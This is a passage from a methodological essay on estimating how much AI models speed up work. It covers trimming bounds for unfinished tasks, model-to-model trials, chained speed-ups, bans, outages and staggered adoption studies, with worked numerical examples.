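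Suppose a coin flip assigns 100 tasks to be done with AI allowed and another 100 without it. Developers finish 95 of the tasks with AI allowed, in an average of 3 hours each, and 80 of the tasks without it, in an average of 4 hours each. Comparing the averages shows a saving of 1 hour per task, but the averages cover different sets of tasks.

The economist Charles Manski fills in each missing result with the most extreme values it could have. Suppose no task could take less than half an hour or more than 20 hours. The true average with AI then lies between 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.9 hours and 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 20 = 3.9 hours. Without AI, it lies between 3.3 and 7.2 hours. AI could therefore save up to 4.3 hours per task or add up to 0.55. The width of this range is the sum of the two missing shares times the distance between the extremes, here 0.25 × 19.5, or about 4.9 hours. More data won't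 narrow it unless people finish a larger share of the tasks.

These bounds require almost no assumptions, but they are often too wide to be useful. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) studied how the Job Corps, a US training programme for disadvantaged young people, affected wages. The programme had randomised its applicants, but only people with jobs have wages, and over 40% had no job four years later. The worst-case bounds on the effect ran from −0.75 to 0.80 in log wages, so the programme could have cut wages by about half or more than doubled them.

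Lee found a way to narrow the range by adding a monotonicity assumption, which in an AI trial means that AI never makes a task less likely to be finished. The 80% of tasks that developers finish without AI are then tasks that they would have finished with it too. Another 15% get finished only with AI, and 5% don't get finished either way. The 95 finished tasks with AI are therefore a mixture of 80 that developers would have finished anyway and 15 that needed AI. The share to remove is:

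Trimmed share = ( 0.95 − 0.80 ) / 0.95 = 15.8%

Nobody knows which 15 tasks these are, but removing them can't change the average more than removing the 15 longest or the 15 shortest would. Suppose the 15 longest average 7 hours and the 15 shortest average 1 hour. The 95 tasks took 285 hours, so the remaining 80 average (285 − 105) / 80 = 2.25 hours if the 15 longest are removed, and (285 − 15) / 80 = 3.375 hours if the 15 shortest are. Since the 80 tasks finished without AI average 4 hours, AI saves an average of between 0.625 and 1.75 hours per task on tasks that developers would finish either way.

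The result doesn't cover the 15% of tasks that developers finish only with AI. A time saving is hard to define for these tasks because nobody would have completed them by hand, so it makes more sense to report the higher completion rate separately. In the Job Corps study, Lee's method ruled out wage effects below −3.7% or above 11.2% by the end of the four years, even after allowing for chance.

Researchers can often narrow the range further. If they assume that tasks finished only with AI are longer, on average, than tasks developers would finish either way, the saving must be at least the 1 hour in the simple comparison. They can also use the developers' forecasts: if developers had forecast that all the unfinished tasks would be long, researchers need to trim only tasks with long forecasts.

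### When agents leave tasks unfinished

The monotonicity assumption is less safe with agents than it sounds. A developer might let an agent rewrite a large part of her project, find that she can't understand the result, and give up on a bug she would have fixed by hand. Or an agent might make it so easy to start new tasks that she leaves several half done. If a task counts as finished only when colleagues have approved the code, it could also get stuck in review. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed records of 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI agents led to longer reviews and more code that needed revision. Both effects could leave more tasks unfinished, though the finding doesn't show that they do.

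The completion data can't prove the assumption. Even if completion rates are equal, some tasks could be finished only with AI and just as many only without it. But Lee describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that doesn't need the assumption, provided the two completion rates add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 175%.

At most 5% of tasks can be ones that developers finish only without AI, since they finish the other 95% with it. Likewise, at most 20% can be ones that they finish only with AI. The researcher therefore trims 5 of the 80 finished tasks without AI and 20 of the 95 with it, choosing the longest or shortest to get the extremes. Suppose the next 5 longest tasks with AI average 4.5 hours and the next 5 shortest 1.5, while the 5 longest tasks without AI average 12 hours and the 5 shortest 1 hour. The full set of results is:

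| Method | Tasks covered | Change in hours with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple comparison | Different tasks in each group | −1.0 |
| Worst-case bounds | All tasks | −4.3 to +0.55 |
| Trimming, if AI never prevents completion | Finished either way | −1.75 to −0.6 |
| Trimming without that assumption | Finished either way | −2.1 to +0.03 |

The conclusion that AI saves time on these tasks depends on the assumption, but only just. Researchers should report both trimmed ranges. They should also ask developers why they abandoned each task, because a few answers such as "the agent broke it" would be a reason to prefer the wider range. All these ranges should also include a margin for chance, especially because the longest 15 tasks could easily have been shorter or longer.

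### People who never enrolled

Trimming can't help with people who never joined the study, because they are missing from both groups. It works because random assignment gives both groups the same mix of tasks, so a difference in completion rates shows how many results are missing from one group but not the other.

Worst-case bounds can be calculated, but they are too wide to be of much use. Suppose a trial finds that AI saves 10% of working time, but half of the invited developers refused, and AI's effect on them could be anything from 50% more time to 90% less. The average effect across all developers then lies between 20% more time and 50% less. TFD's rough figure of 20% less falls within that range, but it came from a guess about the missing half. *Generalizing causal inferences from randomized trials* (2019) notes that methods for extending trial results to non-participants depend on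 assumptions that nobody can verify. Being invited or taking part can also change how people behave, whatever treatment they get.

Researchers can still make these guesses much better by recording a few things about refusers. They should count how many people they invited, how many opened the invitation and how many declined. A two-minute survey could ask those who declined for their main reason, how often they use AI, when they last did a day's work without it and what payment would change their mind. It should also ask how long a few standard tasks would take them with and without AI. If participants answer the same questions, researchers can see whether refusers expect more from AI than participants do or just dislike working without it. The questions should ask about speed and value separately, as METR did in its 2026 survey of technical workers. The median estimate in that survey was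 that AI made respondents 3 times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Researchers should ask participants who hold back tasks to log each one with a one-line description, the forecast hours with and without AI, and the reason for withholding it. Developers will do most of these tasks with AI anyway, so they can also record how long each one took, which leaves only the time by hand unknown. To measure that time for some tasks, researchers could pick a few withheld tasks at random, before anyone starts on them, and offer developers a high rate to do them by hand. Ten 20-hour tasks at $150 an hour would cost $30,000, which is less than it would cost to double everyone's pay in a trial the size of METR's.

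## Comparing a new model with an older one

A developer who won't work without AI for any fee may still agree to use a slightly older model for a day. Giving one group a new model and the other an old one should avoid most refusals, but it measures only how much the new model improves on the old one. Medical researchers accept the same limitation when they can no longer justify a placebo and compare a new treatment with an existing one instead.

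### When a placebo is no longer acceptable

Researchers who can't ethically use a placebo usually test a new drug against an existing one, called an active comparator. The new drug may be cheaper or have fewer side effects, so they often need to show only that it isn't much less effective. Before starting such a study, called a non-inferiority trial, they set a margin, which is the largest loss of benefit they would accept.

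Suppose earlier trials found that an old heart drug prevents 12 deaths per 100 patients compared with a placebo, with a confidence interval from 8 to 16. To be cautious, the researchers use the 8 and require the new drug to keep at least half of that benefit, so the margin is 4 extra deaths per 100. Their trial finds one more death per 100 with the new drug than with the old one, with an interval from 2 fewer to 3.5 more. The new drug passes because 3.5 is below the margin of 4. This implies that it prevents at least 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 deaths per 100 compared with a placebo.

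Nobody in the new trial took a placebo, so the 4.5 depends on the constancy assumption that the old drug still works as well as it did in the earlier trials. If other care has improved and the old drug now prevents only 3 deaths per 100, a new drug with 3.5 more deaths per 100 than the old one is worse than a placebo, but it could still pass.

An AI company faces a similar problem if it wants to show that a new model doesn't give amateurs more dangerous help than the model it already sells. Suppose 10% of amateurs who use the old model complete a mock laboratory task, and 20% of those who use the new one do. If half of each group ignore the model and succeed 5% of the time, the measured rates are 7.5% and 12.5%, and the difference shrinks from 10 points to 5. A company that accepts an increase of up to 6 points could then release a model that it should have held back. Noncompliance makes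 the new model look safer here, so the intention-to-treat effect is not the cautious choice it usually is, and the company also needs to check how much people used each model.

Increases within the margin can also add up across releases. If each release is allowed to raise the success rate by 5 points over the previous one, four releases could raise it by 20. Comparing every release to the same early model prevents this.

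### Estimating the missing placebo group

HIV prevention researchers have found a partial substitute for the constancy assumption. A daily pill can protect people from infection, so trials of newer drugs usually give the control group that pill. If few people in either group catch HIV, both drugs may work, or hardly anyone may have been exposed. To tell which, researchers estimate how many infections an untreated group would have had.

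They test everyone who comes to be screened for the trial, before anyone gets a drug, and use a further blood test to find out who caught HIV recently. Then:

Yearly infection rate ≈ recent infections / ( uninfected people × years for which an infection counts as recent )

If 7,300 people are uninfected, 73 have a recent infection, and an infection counts as recent for half a year, the rate of new infections is 73 / (7,300 × 0.5), or 2% a year. Researchers also correct for old infections that the test misclassifies as recent.

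The PURPOSE 1 trial, published in 2024, used this method with young women in South Africa and Uganda.

| Group | Infections per 100 women per year |
| --- | --- |
| Untreated, estimated from screening | 2.41 |
| Standard daily pill | 1.69 |
| Newer daily pill | 2.02 |
| Injection twice a year | 0 |

In an earlier trial with couples in Kenya and Uganda, the standard pill cut infections by 75%. If it had worked equally well in PURPOSE 1, the untreated rate would have been 1.69 / 0.25, or about 6.8, nearly three times the estimate from screening. The newer pill would then seem to prevent 70% of infections. It prevented only 16% when measured against the screening estimate, and chance could explain that reduction. The standard pill was the same drug in both trials, but many of the women in PURPOSE 1 rarely took it.

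The screening estimate also has a weakness, because women who join a trial get condoms, advice and regular tests, which may lower their risk whichever drug they take.

For AI, the closest equivalent is an old record of how long people took to do tasks without it. The LessWrong essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests reusing tasks that METR timed people on without AI, but warns that AI can now do these tasks alone and that they no longer reflect the work that matters most. New timings are a problem for a different reason. *cyborg evals*, another essay, argues that engineers who depend on AI are now much slower without it than engineers were before, and illustrates this with a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 now.

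### METR's fixed-task pilot

METR's pilot, published on 30 November 2026, randomly assigned people to Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. Everyone worked on the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training. The Opus 4.6 group worked for eight hours, and people with Fable 5 needed 4.4 hours to match its result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

Using one fixed task stops people from withholding tasks, and it also keeps differences in task difficulty from affecting the comparison. However, the speed-up depends on which result the researchers pick as the target, as these invented running times show.

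| Active hours worked | Script's running time, older model | Script's running time, newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 2 | 70 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 4 | 50 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 8 | 40 minutes | 38 minutes |

People with the newer model take 4 hours to match the result that people with the older model reach in 8, a 2x speed-up. But they take only 1 hour to match the older model's 4-hour result, a 4x speed-up. If researchers compare only the final scripts, the newer model looks 5% better, because both groups are running out of improvements to make and their scores bunch together near the fastest time the hardware allows. If the task were easy enough for both groups to reach that limit in the first hour, even a large difference between the models could disappear. Researchers should choose a task with plenty of room for improvement and report the whole curve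 of scores over time.

METR measured active human time, so an hour the model works while the participant has lunch shouldn't count. This measure is sensible if human attention is the scarce resource, but it leaves out computing costs and delays. It also doesn't show what the person contributed. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* recommends comparing people who use AI with AI working alone. If Fable 5 could have produced the same script alone, the 1.8 would mostly measure the models rather than how researchers work with them.

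METR described the pilot as a test of the method, in a type of note that gets less review than its research posts. The 1.8 also comes from a single script. Recruiting more people to work on that script would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether the speed-up holds for other research. Optimising a script has a clear score, whereas a researcher also has to decide which experiments are worth running. Writing about benchmarks for AI research in July, METR (2026) similarly thought that AI agents could plausibly do well on many textbook or toy problems without being able to improve the highly optimised algorithms that leading companies use.

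Using several tasks would help, but the choice of tasks can bias the result. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* points out that AI companies train new models on work that is valuable and easy to check, and that researchers like to use the same kind of work in tests. A new model may therefore show a larger speed-up in a trial than at work.

### Multiplying the links

Many people would like to turn the 1.8 into an uplift over no AI. With Y as the hours a task takes, the total speed-up is the product of two links:

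Y(0) / Y(new) = [ Y(old) / Y(new) ] × [ Y(0) / Y(old) ]

The equation is always true for one person and one task. It can fail badly when the two links come from different tasks. Suppose a developer has a bug to fix and a script to speed up:

| Task | Hours without AI | Hours with older model | Hours with newer model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Script | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 3 |

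In one study, people work 2 times as fast on the bug with the older model as with no AI. In another, people work 4 times as fast on the script with the newer model as with the older one. Multiplying these speed-ups gives 8 times, but the newer model's speed-up over no AI is only 2 times on the bug, 4 times on the script, and 2.7 times on both together. The studies also have to match in participants and outcome measures. A speed-up measured in hours can't be multiplied by a gain in quality scores, and a result from novices may be wrong for experts.

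METR has no reliable measurement of the second comparison, Opus 4.6 against no AI. Developers in its early-2025 trial worked on their own projects and mostly used older Claude Sonnet models. Its next trial lost too many people and tasks to give a reliable result, and METR (2026) expects such losses to get worse as AI improves.

Even the early-2025 link is less certain than its confidence interval indicates. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* reanalysed that trial, assuming that AI's effect varies between studies as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Under that assumption, the results of repeated trials could range from 55% less time with AI to 193% more. If we generously assume that Opus 4.6 was no better than the Sonnet models and that the 1.8 is exact, the product still ranges from about 0.6 to 4, so Fable 5 could be slowing people down considerably or making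 them four times as fast.

Longer chains make this worse. Suppose each new model is 1.5 times as fast as the last, with a 95% interval from 1 to 2.25, and the errors in different links are independent. On a logarithmic scale the links add up, and so do the squares of their standard errors, which gives:

| Links in the chain | Estimated total speed-up | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.3 |
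| 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 to 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 1.7 to 6.8 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 2.3 to 11.4 |

With four links, the top of the interval is five times the bottom. Independent errors partly cancel, but a bias shared by every link compounds. If every trial uses tasks that favor the newer model and so overstates its speed-up by 10%, a chain of four trials overstates the total speed-up by 46%. The table's intervals don't include this error.

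### Measuring both links in one trial

The safest way to match the comparison between models with the comparison to no AI is to include several models and a no-AI group in the same trial. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to no AI. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 for good work, which probably helps explain why people accepted the no-AI group.

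Merali reports that having any AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81%, and that each year of progress in the models cut time per task by 8%. These figures can't be combined directly because one measures earnings per minute and the other measures time per task.

The 81% is based on average earnings per minute, which give a lot of weight to people who finish very quickly, so it doesn't mean that people finished in just over half the time. For example, someone who does a $15 task in 20 minutes earns $0.75 a minute, and someone who does it in 5 minutes earns $3, so the average is $1.88. Together, though, they earn $30 in 25 minutes, or $1.20 a minute. Merali puts the average time without AI at around 25 minutes, about the same as the average for all participants, so the typical saving in minutes may have been much smaller than 81% suggests.

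The 8% seems to include some of the benefit of having any AI at all, because Merali dated each model by the number of months between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and the model's release, and gave the no-AI group a value of zero months. Suppose three equally large groups use no AI, a model from month 12 and a model from month 24, and both models cut the time by exactly 20%. A line fitted to the logarithm of time would show an improvement of 11% a year, even though the newer model was no better than the older one. The distortion could be smaller in Merali's data, where the no-AI group may have been less than a third of the total. Fitting the trend only to people with AI would avoid it.

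The effect of training compute on productivity also varies with the work. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), an earlier experiment with 300 translators, found that a tenfold increase in training compute made people 12.3% faster and improved their grades. In the 2025 experiment, the same increase cut time by 6.3%, and the quality of people's work with AI did not improve from one generation of models to the next, even though the quality of the models' unaided work did. Merali suggests that people stop once the work seems good enough. If so, a trial that compares two models only through the people using them may find little difference in quality, even when one model is much better.

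### Giving everyone the same AI

Researchers can also give both groups the same model and randomise how people use it. Everyone keeps access to AI, so few people should refuse to take part. The result can help an employer choose between training courses, but it doesn't show what AI adds or which model is better.

Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, ran such an experiment with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. who had signed up for an AI training day. All had Microsoft Copilot. They worked in pairs on a one-page plan for adopting AI, then individually on a response to concerns about it. Control pairs worked on the plan however they liked. The other pairs had to discuss it aloud on a video call and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. Before the individual task, the control group got ordinary lessons on Copilot, while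 the other group learned to treat AI as a "thought partner".

Pairs given the set procedure produced fewer and worse documents. The thought-partner lessons were associated with better individual work, but only among the best documents.

The experiment had several flaws that a model-to-model trial could easily share. The control group worked in the morning and the other group in the afternoon, so tiredness could explain part of any difference. Of the 165 people in the afternoon group whose behaviour Farach and colleagues could classify, only 37 used Copilot jointly as intended, and 77 never managed to meet their partner online. The result therefore reflects the effect of trying to impose the procedure, including the technical problems, more than the effect of following it. The analysis of the individual task also covers only 210 of the 388 participants. Giving both groups AI got people to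 take part, but it didn't stop them from leaving work unfinished.

The same people got both the procedure and the thought-partner lessons, so a frustrating first task may have affected the second. Farach and colleagues think the afternoon group's opinion of AI rose more during the second task because it was probably recovering from the first. Assigning people in the same session to four groups, which got the procedure, the lessons, both or neither, would have separated the effects.

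### Downgrades and retired models

People can resent being given an old model almost as much as having none. A developer who uses the newest model every day may refuse to join a trial that could assign her to its predecessor, or may join and secretly use the newest model through her own account. She may also write instructions that suit the new model and get poor results from the old one until she readjusts. The gap between the models would then be larger on her first day than after a month. Researchers can reduce this effect by letting everyone practise with their assigned model before measurement begins.

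Companies also withdraw old models, and governments can block access to models. A US export-control order shut off Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks in June 2026, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Once a model is gone, researchers can't go back and run a comparison they missed. They could instead run a small trial at each release, while both the old and new models are available. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that testing a new model on 50 one-hour tasks would cost around $10,000.

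Researchers could also add a reference group that always uses the same downloadable model, which no company can withdraw. They could then compare every new model directly with the reference, however many releases came between them. This would work for a few years at most, because people would eventually object to using the reference model as much as they now object to working without AI.

### When the model-to-model figure is enough

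A company deciding whether to upgrade needs to know only the difference between the two models. If the newer model costs $200 more per developer each month and saves each developer five more hours, worth $60 each, the company gains $100 per developer each month, regardless of how much the developers would get done without AI. The difference is also enough for a team choosing between two suppliers, or for a forecaster who wants to know whether progress from one model to the next is speeding up.

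Evaluators can also use the comparison to decide which models need closer study. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on its results in a test of speeding up AI training and on information from Anthropic. A step of that size is a good reason to study a model more closely, even if nobody knows how much Fable 5.1 helps compared with no AI.

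A safety team needs good evidence that the older model is safe before it can rely solely on a comparison between the two models. If 10% of amateurs can complete a dangerous task with the older model and 11% can with the new one, the new model adds little risk. But if only 1% could do it without AI, both models are dangerous, and a trial that compares only the two models would not show this.

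## Learning from outages, bans and staggered adoption

A government ban or a server outage can take AI away from people who would not have volunteered to give it up. Economists call such events natural experiments. Because these events create a control group without asking for consent, people can't decline to join or hold back tasks from the study. But the people who lose AI are not chosen at random, so they may differ from the people who keep it.

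### Comparing changes instead of levels

Suppose a regulator blocks a coding assistant in one country for a month, while developers in a neighbouring country keep it.

| Developers | Tasks a week before the ban | Tasks a week during the ban | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost the assistant | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Kept the assistant | 12 | 13 | +1 |

During the ban the two groups are 5 tasks apart, but they were already 2 apart before it. Comparing the first group only with its own past gives a loss of 2, which ignores whatever made work pick up next door. Difference-in-differences subtracts one change from the other:

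Effect = ( lost, during − lost, before ) − ( kept, during − kept, before )

Here that is −2 − 1 = −3, so the ban cost 3 tasks a week.

The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban, which economists call parallel trends. Let N be the change that the first group would have seen without the ban, and K the change in the second group. Then:

Difference-in-differences = true effect + ( N − K )

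If the first country had a public holiday that month and its output would have stayed flat anyway, N is 0, K is 1, and the true effect is −2 instead of −3. Nobody can observe N, but researchers can check whether the groups moved together before the event. If they did, the assumption is more believable, though still not proven.

The result also depends on whether the change is measured in tasks or percentages. If both groups would have grown by 10% without the ban, the first would have gained 1 task and the second 1.2. A comparison in tasks would then show a small loss even if the ban had no effect, while a comparison in percentages would not.

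Without a comparison group, a general trend can look like an effect of AI. Awan (2026) followed 669 developers before and after they started working with AI agents and found that their code reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. Reviews changed in the same way among 228 developers on projects without any agent activity, so the agents were probably not the cause.

### The Fable 5 suspension

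Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, citing national security. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted, Anthropic said it had to cut off every customer to comply, though its other models stayed available. Access returned on 1 July.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, studied what happened using public records from GitHub, a code-hosting site. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can add a line to a pull request naming the model used. Hua found 297 developers who opened at least one pull request naming Fable 5 in the model's first three days. The control group was 8,908 developers whose pull requests named Opus 4.8, the next-best model available, and never Fable 5.

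| Phase in 2026 | Fable 5 | Share of the Fable group's labelled pull requests that named it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 May to 9 June | Not yet released | |
| 9 to 12 June | Available | 82.3% |
| 15 to 30 June | Suspended | 0.9% |
| 2 to 15 July | Available again | 26.9% |

Hua left out the days just after each switch, because pull requests from those days might contain code written earlier with the other model. The outcome was whether a project merged the pull request, meaning accepted it into its code, within seven days. Hua fitted this equation:

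Y = α + γ + β₀·P₀ + β₁·P₁ + β₃·P₃ + ε

Y is 1 if the project merged the pull request in time and 0 otherwise. α adjusts for each developer's usual merge rate and γ for anything that affected everyone on the same day. P₀, P₁ and P₃ mark the Fable group's pull requests before the release, during the first three days and after access returned. The suspension has no term of its own, so each β compares a phase with the suspension. The effect of access is the average of β₁ and β₃.

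Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Developers with access didn't use Fable 5 for every pull request, so the effect of using it is estimated by dividing by the 54-point difference in use, as in the complier calculation. This gives an increase of 2.7 points in the merge rate of pull requests that used it (interval −2.6 to +8.0).

β₀ is a useful check because it compares two phases in which nobody had Fable 5, so it should be near zero. It came out at −2.6 points, with an interval from −6.2 to +1.1. Chance could explain that, but it is nearly twice the size of the estimated effect. The design can probably rule out a large change in the merge rate, but not detect one of a point or two.

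In a separate analysis, Hua pooled five upgrades within Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet families, covering 1,208 developers who switched to the new model within a week of its release. Their merge rate fell by 0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2), although the new models scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Those who switched had 2.4% more pull requests merged per week than developers who didn't (−4.9% to +10.2%). These estimates are more precise than those from the suspension, but the developers chose whether to upgrade, so no outside event determined who was in each group.

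### Why the merge rate could hardly move

Hua's title claims more than the data can support. The Fable group already had 92.7% of its pull requests merged before the model came out, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that a developer considered her own work finished. If Fable 5 let her finish in one hour what took two with Opus 4.8, the merge rate would stay the same, because she would merge the work either way.

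Faster work might instead show up as more pull requests. The Fable group opened 4.8 per developer per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so losing the model didn't visibly slow them down. But Hua had no reliable control group for this count, because the control developers' numbers fell from 6.5 to 3.4 a day over the same period, partly because of how Hua had sampled them. Fable 5 was also a small part of the Fable group's work. They named it in only 14% of all their pull requests in the first three days and 2% after it returned, though they may have used it for others without a label.

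Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. That would help explain why this result differs from the 1.8-fold speed-up in METR's pilot, where participants developed a script as far as they could, so a better model could help more. METR also used a weaker baseline, comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 rather than Opus 4.8.

The suspension provides very little evidence about working without AI, because 74.6% of the Fable group's labelled pull requests named Opus 4.8 while Fable 5 was unavailable. It is also a poor guide to losing a tool people depend on, since these developers had had Fable 5 for only three days. The effect of Fable 5's return is hard to isolate because the return phase overlapped with a public holiday, the release of another Anthropic model and a temporary limit on subscribers' use of Fable 5. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code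 pull requests name a model in their description, although Hua found that projects merged pull requests that named a model about as often as those that did not.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

In an earlier ban, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide for about four weeks from the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 GitHub users, comparing those in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. Easter fell at the end of the ban's first week, so they compared only the four working days before the ban with the first four after it began.

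Over the first two working days of the ban, less experienced users in Italy became about 10% more likely to record any output on a given day, and the quality of their work rose too. Experienced users' overall output didn't change, but the amount of routine work they did, such as fixing bugs, fell slightly. Kreitmeir and Raschky think ChatGPT may have been slowing less experienced users down, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong.

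The first version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), instead emphasized a drop in software releases over the same two days, followed by a quick recovery. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) also studied the ban and found that novices' productivity fell by 15.2% and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended. It found no significant change for more experienced users.

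The two studies of this event found opposite results for novices, perhaps partly because they measured different things over different periods. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded only whether a user did anything on a given day, so a developer who made one small fix counted the same as one who made ten. Four days is also too short to tell a lasting change from a reaction to the news. Neither result deserves much confidence, and both concern a chatbot from early 2023.

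The ban also left Italians with other ways to use AI. GitHub Copilot and some rival chatbots still worked, and Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative signs that Italians turned to virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. As in the Fable 5 suspension, the comparison was between one tool and its substitutes.

Outside programming, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian firms most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed firms. Share prices reflect investors' guesses about the future, so the difference doesn't measure lost work. A more direct sign is that financial analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same Italian firm. News about the firm can't explain that gap, because both groups covered it.

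### Outages and postponed work

Outages are shorter than bans but far more common, so researchers can average over many of them. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and computing providers and matched it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Traders there write programs that exploit price differences between cryptocurrency exchanges, and the blockchain records the release of each program and every trade it makes.

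Wu estimated how many traders release a new program around an eight-hour outage of AI coding services, relative to the usual number:

| Day | Traders releasing a program | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |

The outage seems to have reduced releases by a third on the first day. Over the four days, the reduction is about 15%, with an interval from almost nothing to 31%. The rebound on the last day could be chance, but if it is real, some of the missing work was only delayed. Any catching up after the fourth day would make the overall loss smaller still.

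Programs that were already running kept trading at 99% of their usual rate, so a general failure of the network can't explain the drop. But Wu couldn't see which traders used AI, so the figures average over people who depend on it and people who never use it.

A study that looks only at the outage itself can easily overstate how much work was lost, because people may postpone tasks until AI is back. Suppose a developer normally finishes 5 tasks a day. During a one-day outage she finishes 2, partly because she postpones 2 others, and the next day she finishes 7. Compared with a normal day, she finished 3 fewer tasks during the outage, but over both days she finished 9 instead of 10, a loss of only 1. Comparing the outage with the day after is even more misleading, since it counts the postponed tasks twice and gives a gap of 5.

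Even the 1 task isn't pure uplift. It includes time she spent waiting, retrying and looking for another tool, which someone who had never had AI would not have lost. For a short withdrawal:

Measured drop = lost uplift + disruption + postponed work − help from substitutes

The second and third terms make AI look more useful than it is, and the last makes it look less useful. In a longer withdrawal, people are less able to postpone work but have more time to find substitutes.

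Outages also don't happen at random. In Wu's registry, 19% of the AI disruptions with a stated cause came from too much demand. If services fail when people are working hardest, output during an outage may look almost normal even though it is well below what it would have been without the outage. Comparing the outage with the same hour and weekday in other weeks helps, but it doesn't account for a surge in work on that particular day.

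Investors also seem to trade less when ChatGPT is down. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimates that small investors' trading volume falls by 5.6%, and research reported by Singapore Management University puts the drop in trading volume at roughly 10%. This shows that people rely on the chatbot, but they aren't necessarily worse off for trading less.

### When a company hands out AI gradually

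Researchers can also study people as they gain access to AI. Staggered adoption resembles a stepped-wedge trial, except that managers decide who gets AI first instead of choosing the order at random.

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) studied 5,172 human customer-support agents at a large American software company. Mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during customer chats. Two trainers ran all the introductory sessions alongside their other work, so agents on the same team got access months apart.

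Agents with the assistant resolved 2.5 problems an hour and agents who never got it resolved 1.7, a difference of 0.8. But the first group had already resolved 2.0 an hour before it had the assistant, so that difference overstates the assistant's effect. After allowing for differences between agents, general trends and growing experience, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated a gain of 0.30 an hour, or 15%. The least skilled agents gained 36% and the most skilled gained almost nothing.

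Managers decided who got access first, and they may have favoured people who were about to improve. To check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date an agent's team first got access as an instrumental variable for the agent's own start date. The estimated gain rose from 0.30 to 0.55 an hour. This gives no sign that the managers' choices had inflated the original estimate, but the gap between the two estimates leaves the size of the benefit rather uncertain.

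They also looked at outages, and the result is a problem for using outages as a control condition. Agents who had used the assistant for a few months handled chats faster than before they got it, even while it was down. Their chats were 15% to 25% shorter during outages and 10% to 15% shorter at other times. The outages were few and may have involved easier chats, so the difference between the ranges means little. But if the agents had learned from the assistant's suggestions, comparing outages with ordinary days would show no uplift, because the agents kept the benefit when they lost the tool.

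### Code that waits for review

The largest study of staggered adoption among programmers covers much newer tools. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted AI coding tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. Their records run from January 2021 to March 2026 and come from Jellyfish, a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams.

| Measure | Effect of AI assistants | Effect of AI agents |
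| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks completed and in use | Small, could be chance | Small, could be chance |

All three increases in code from agents were statistically significant, but only the increase in commits was significant for assistants. These are the effects of a firm adopting the tool, and some of its engineers may never use it, so the effect on those who do is probably larger.

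The last row matters most to an employer. Code increased by 30% after firms adopted agents, but Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12% in completed tasks. To check whether tasks had simply become bigger, they used machine learning to predict how long each would take, and found no sign of this.

Their explanation is a bottleneck in code review. Suppose a team writes 10 pull requests a week and its reviewers can handle 11. If agents raise the number written to 13, the team completes only 11, so 30% more pull requests lead to only 10% more output. The firms' records fit this explanation, since reviews took longer and involved more comments and revisions.

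Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar pattern, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. Developers with AI tools increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but started only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. A trial that times one developer on one task would miss this bottleneck unless it also counted her colleagues' time.

### Why early adopters may differ

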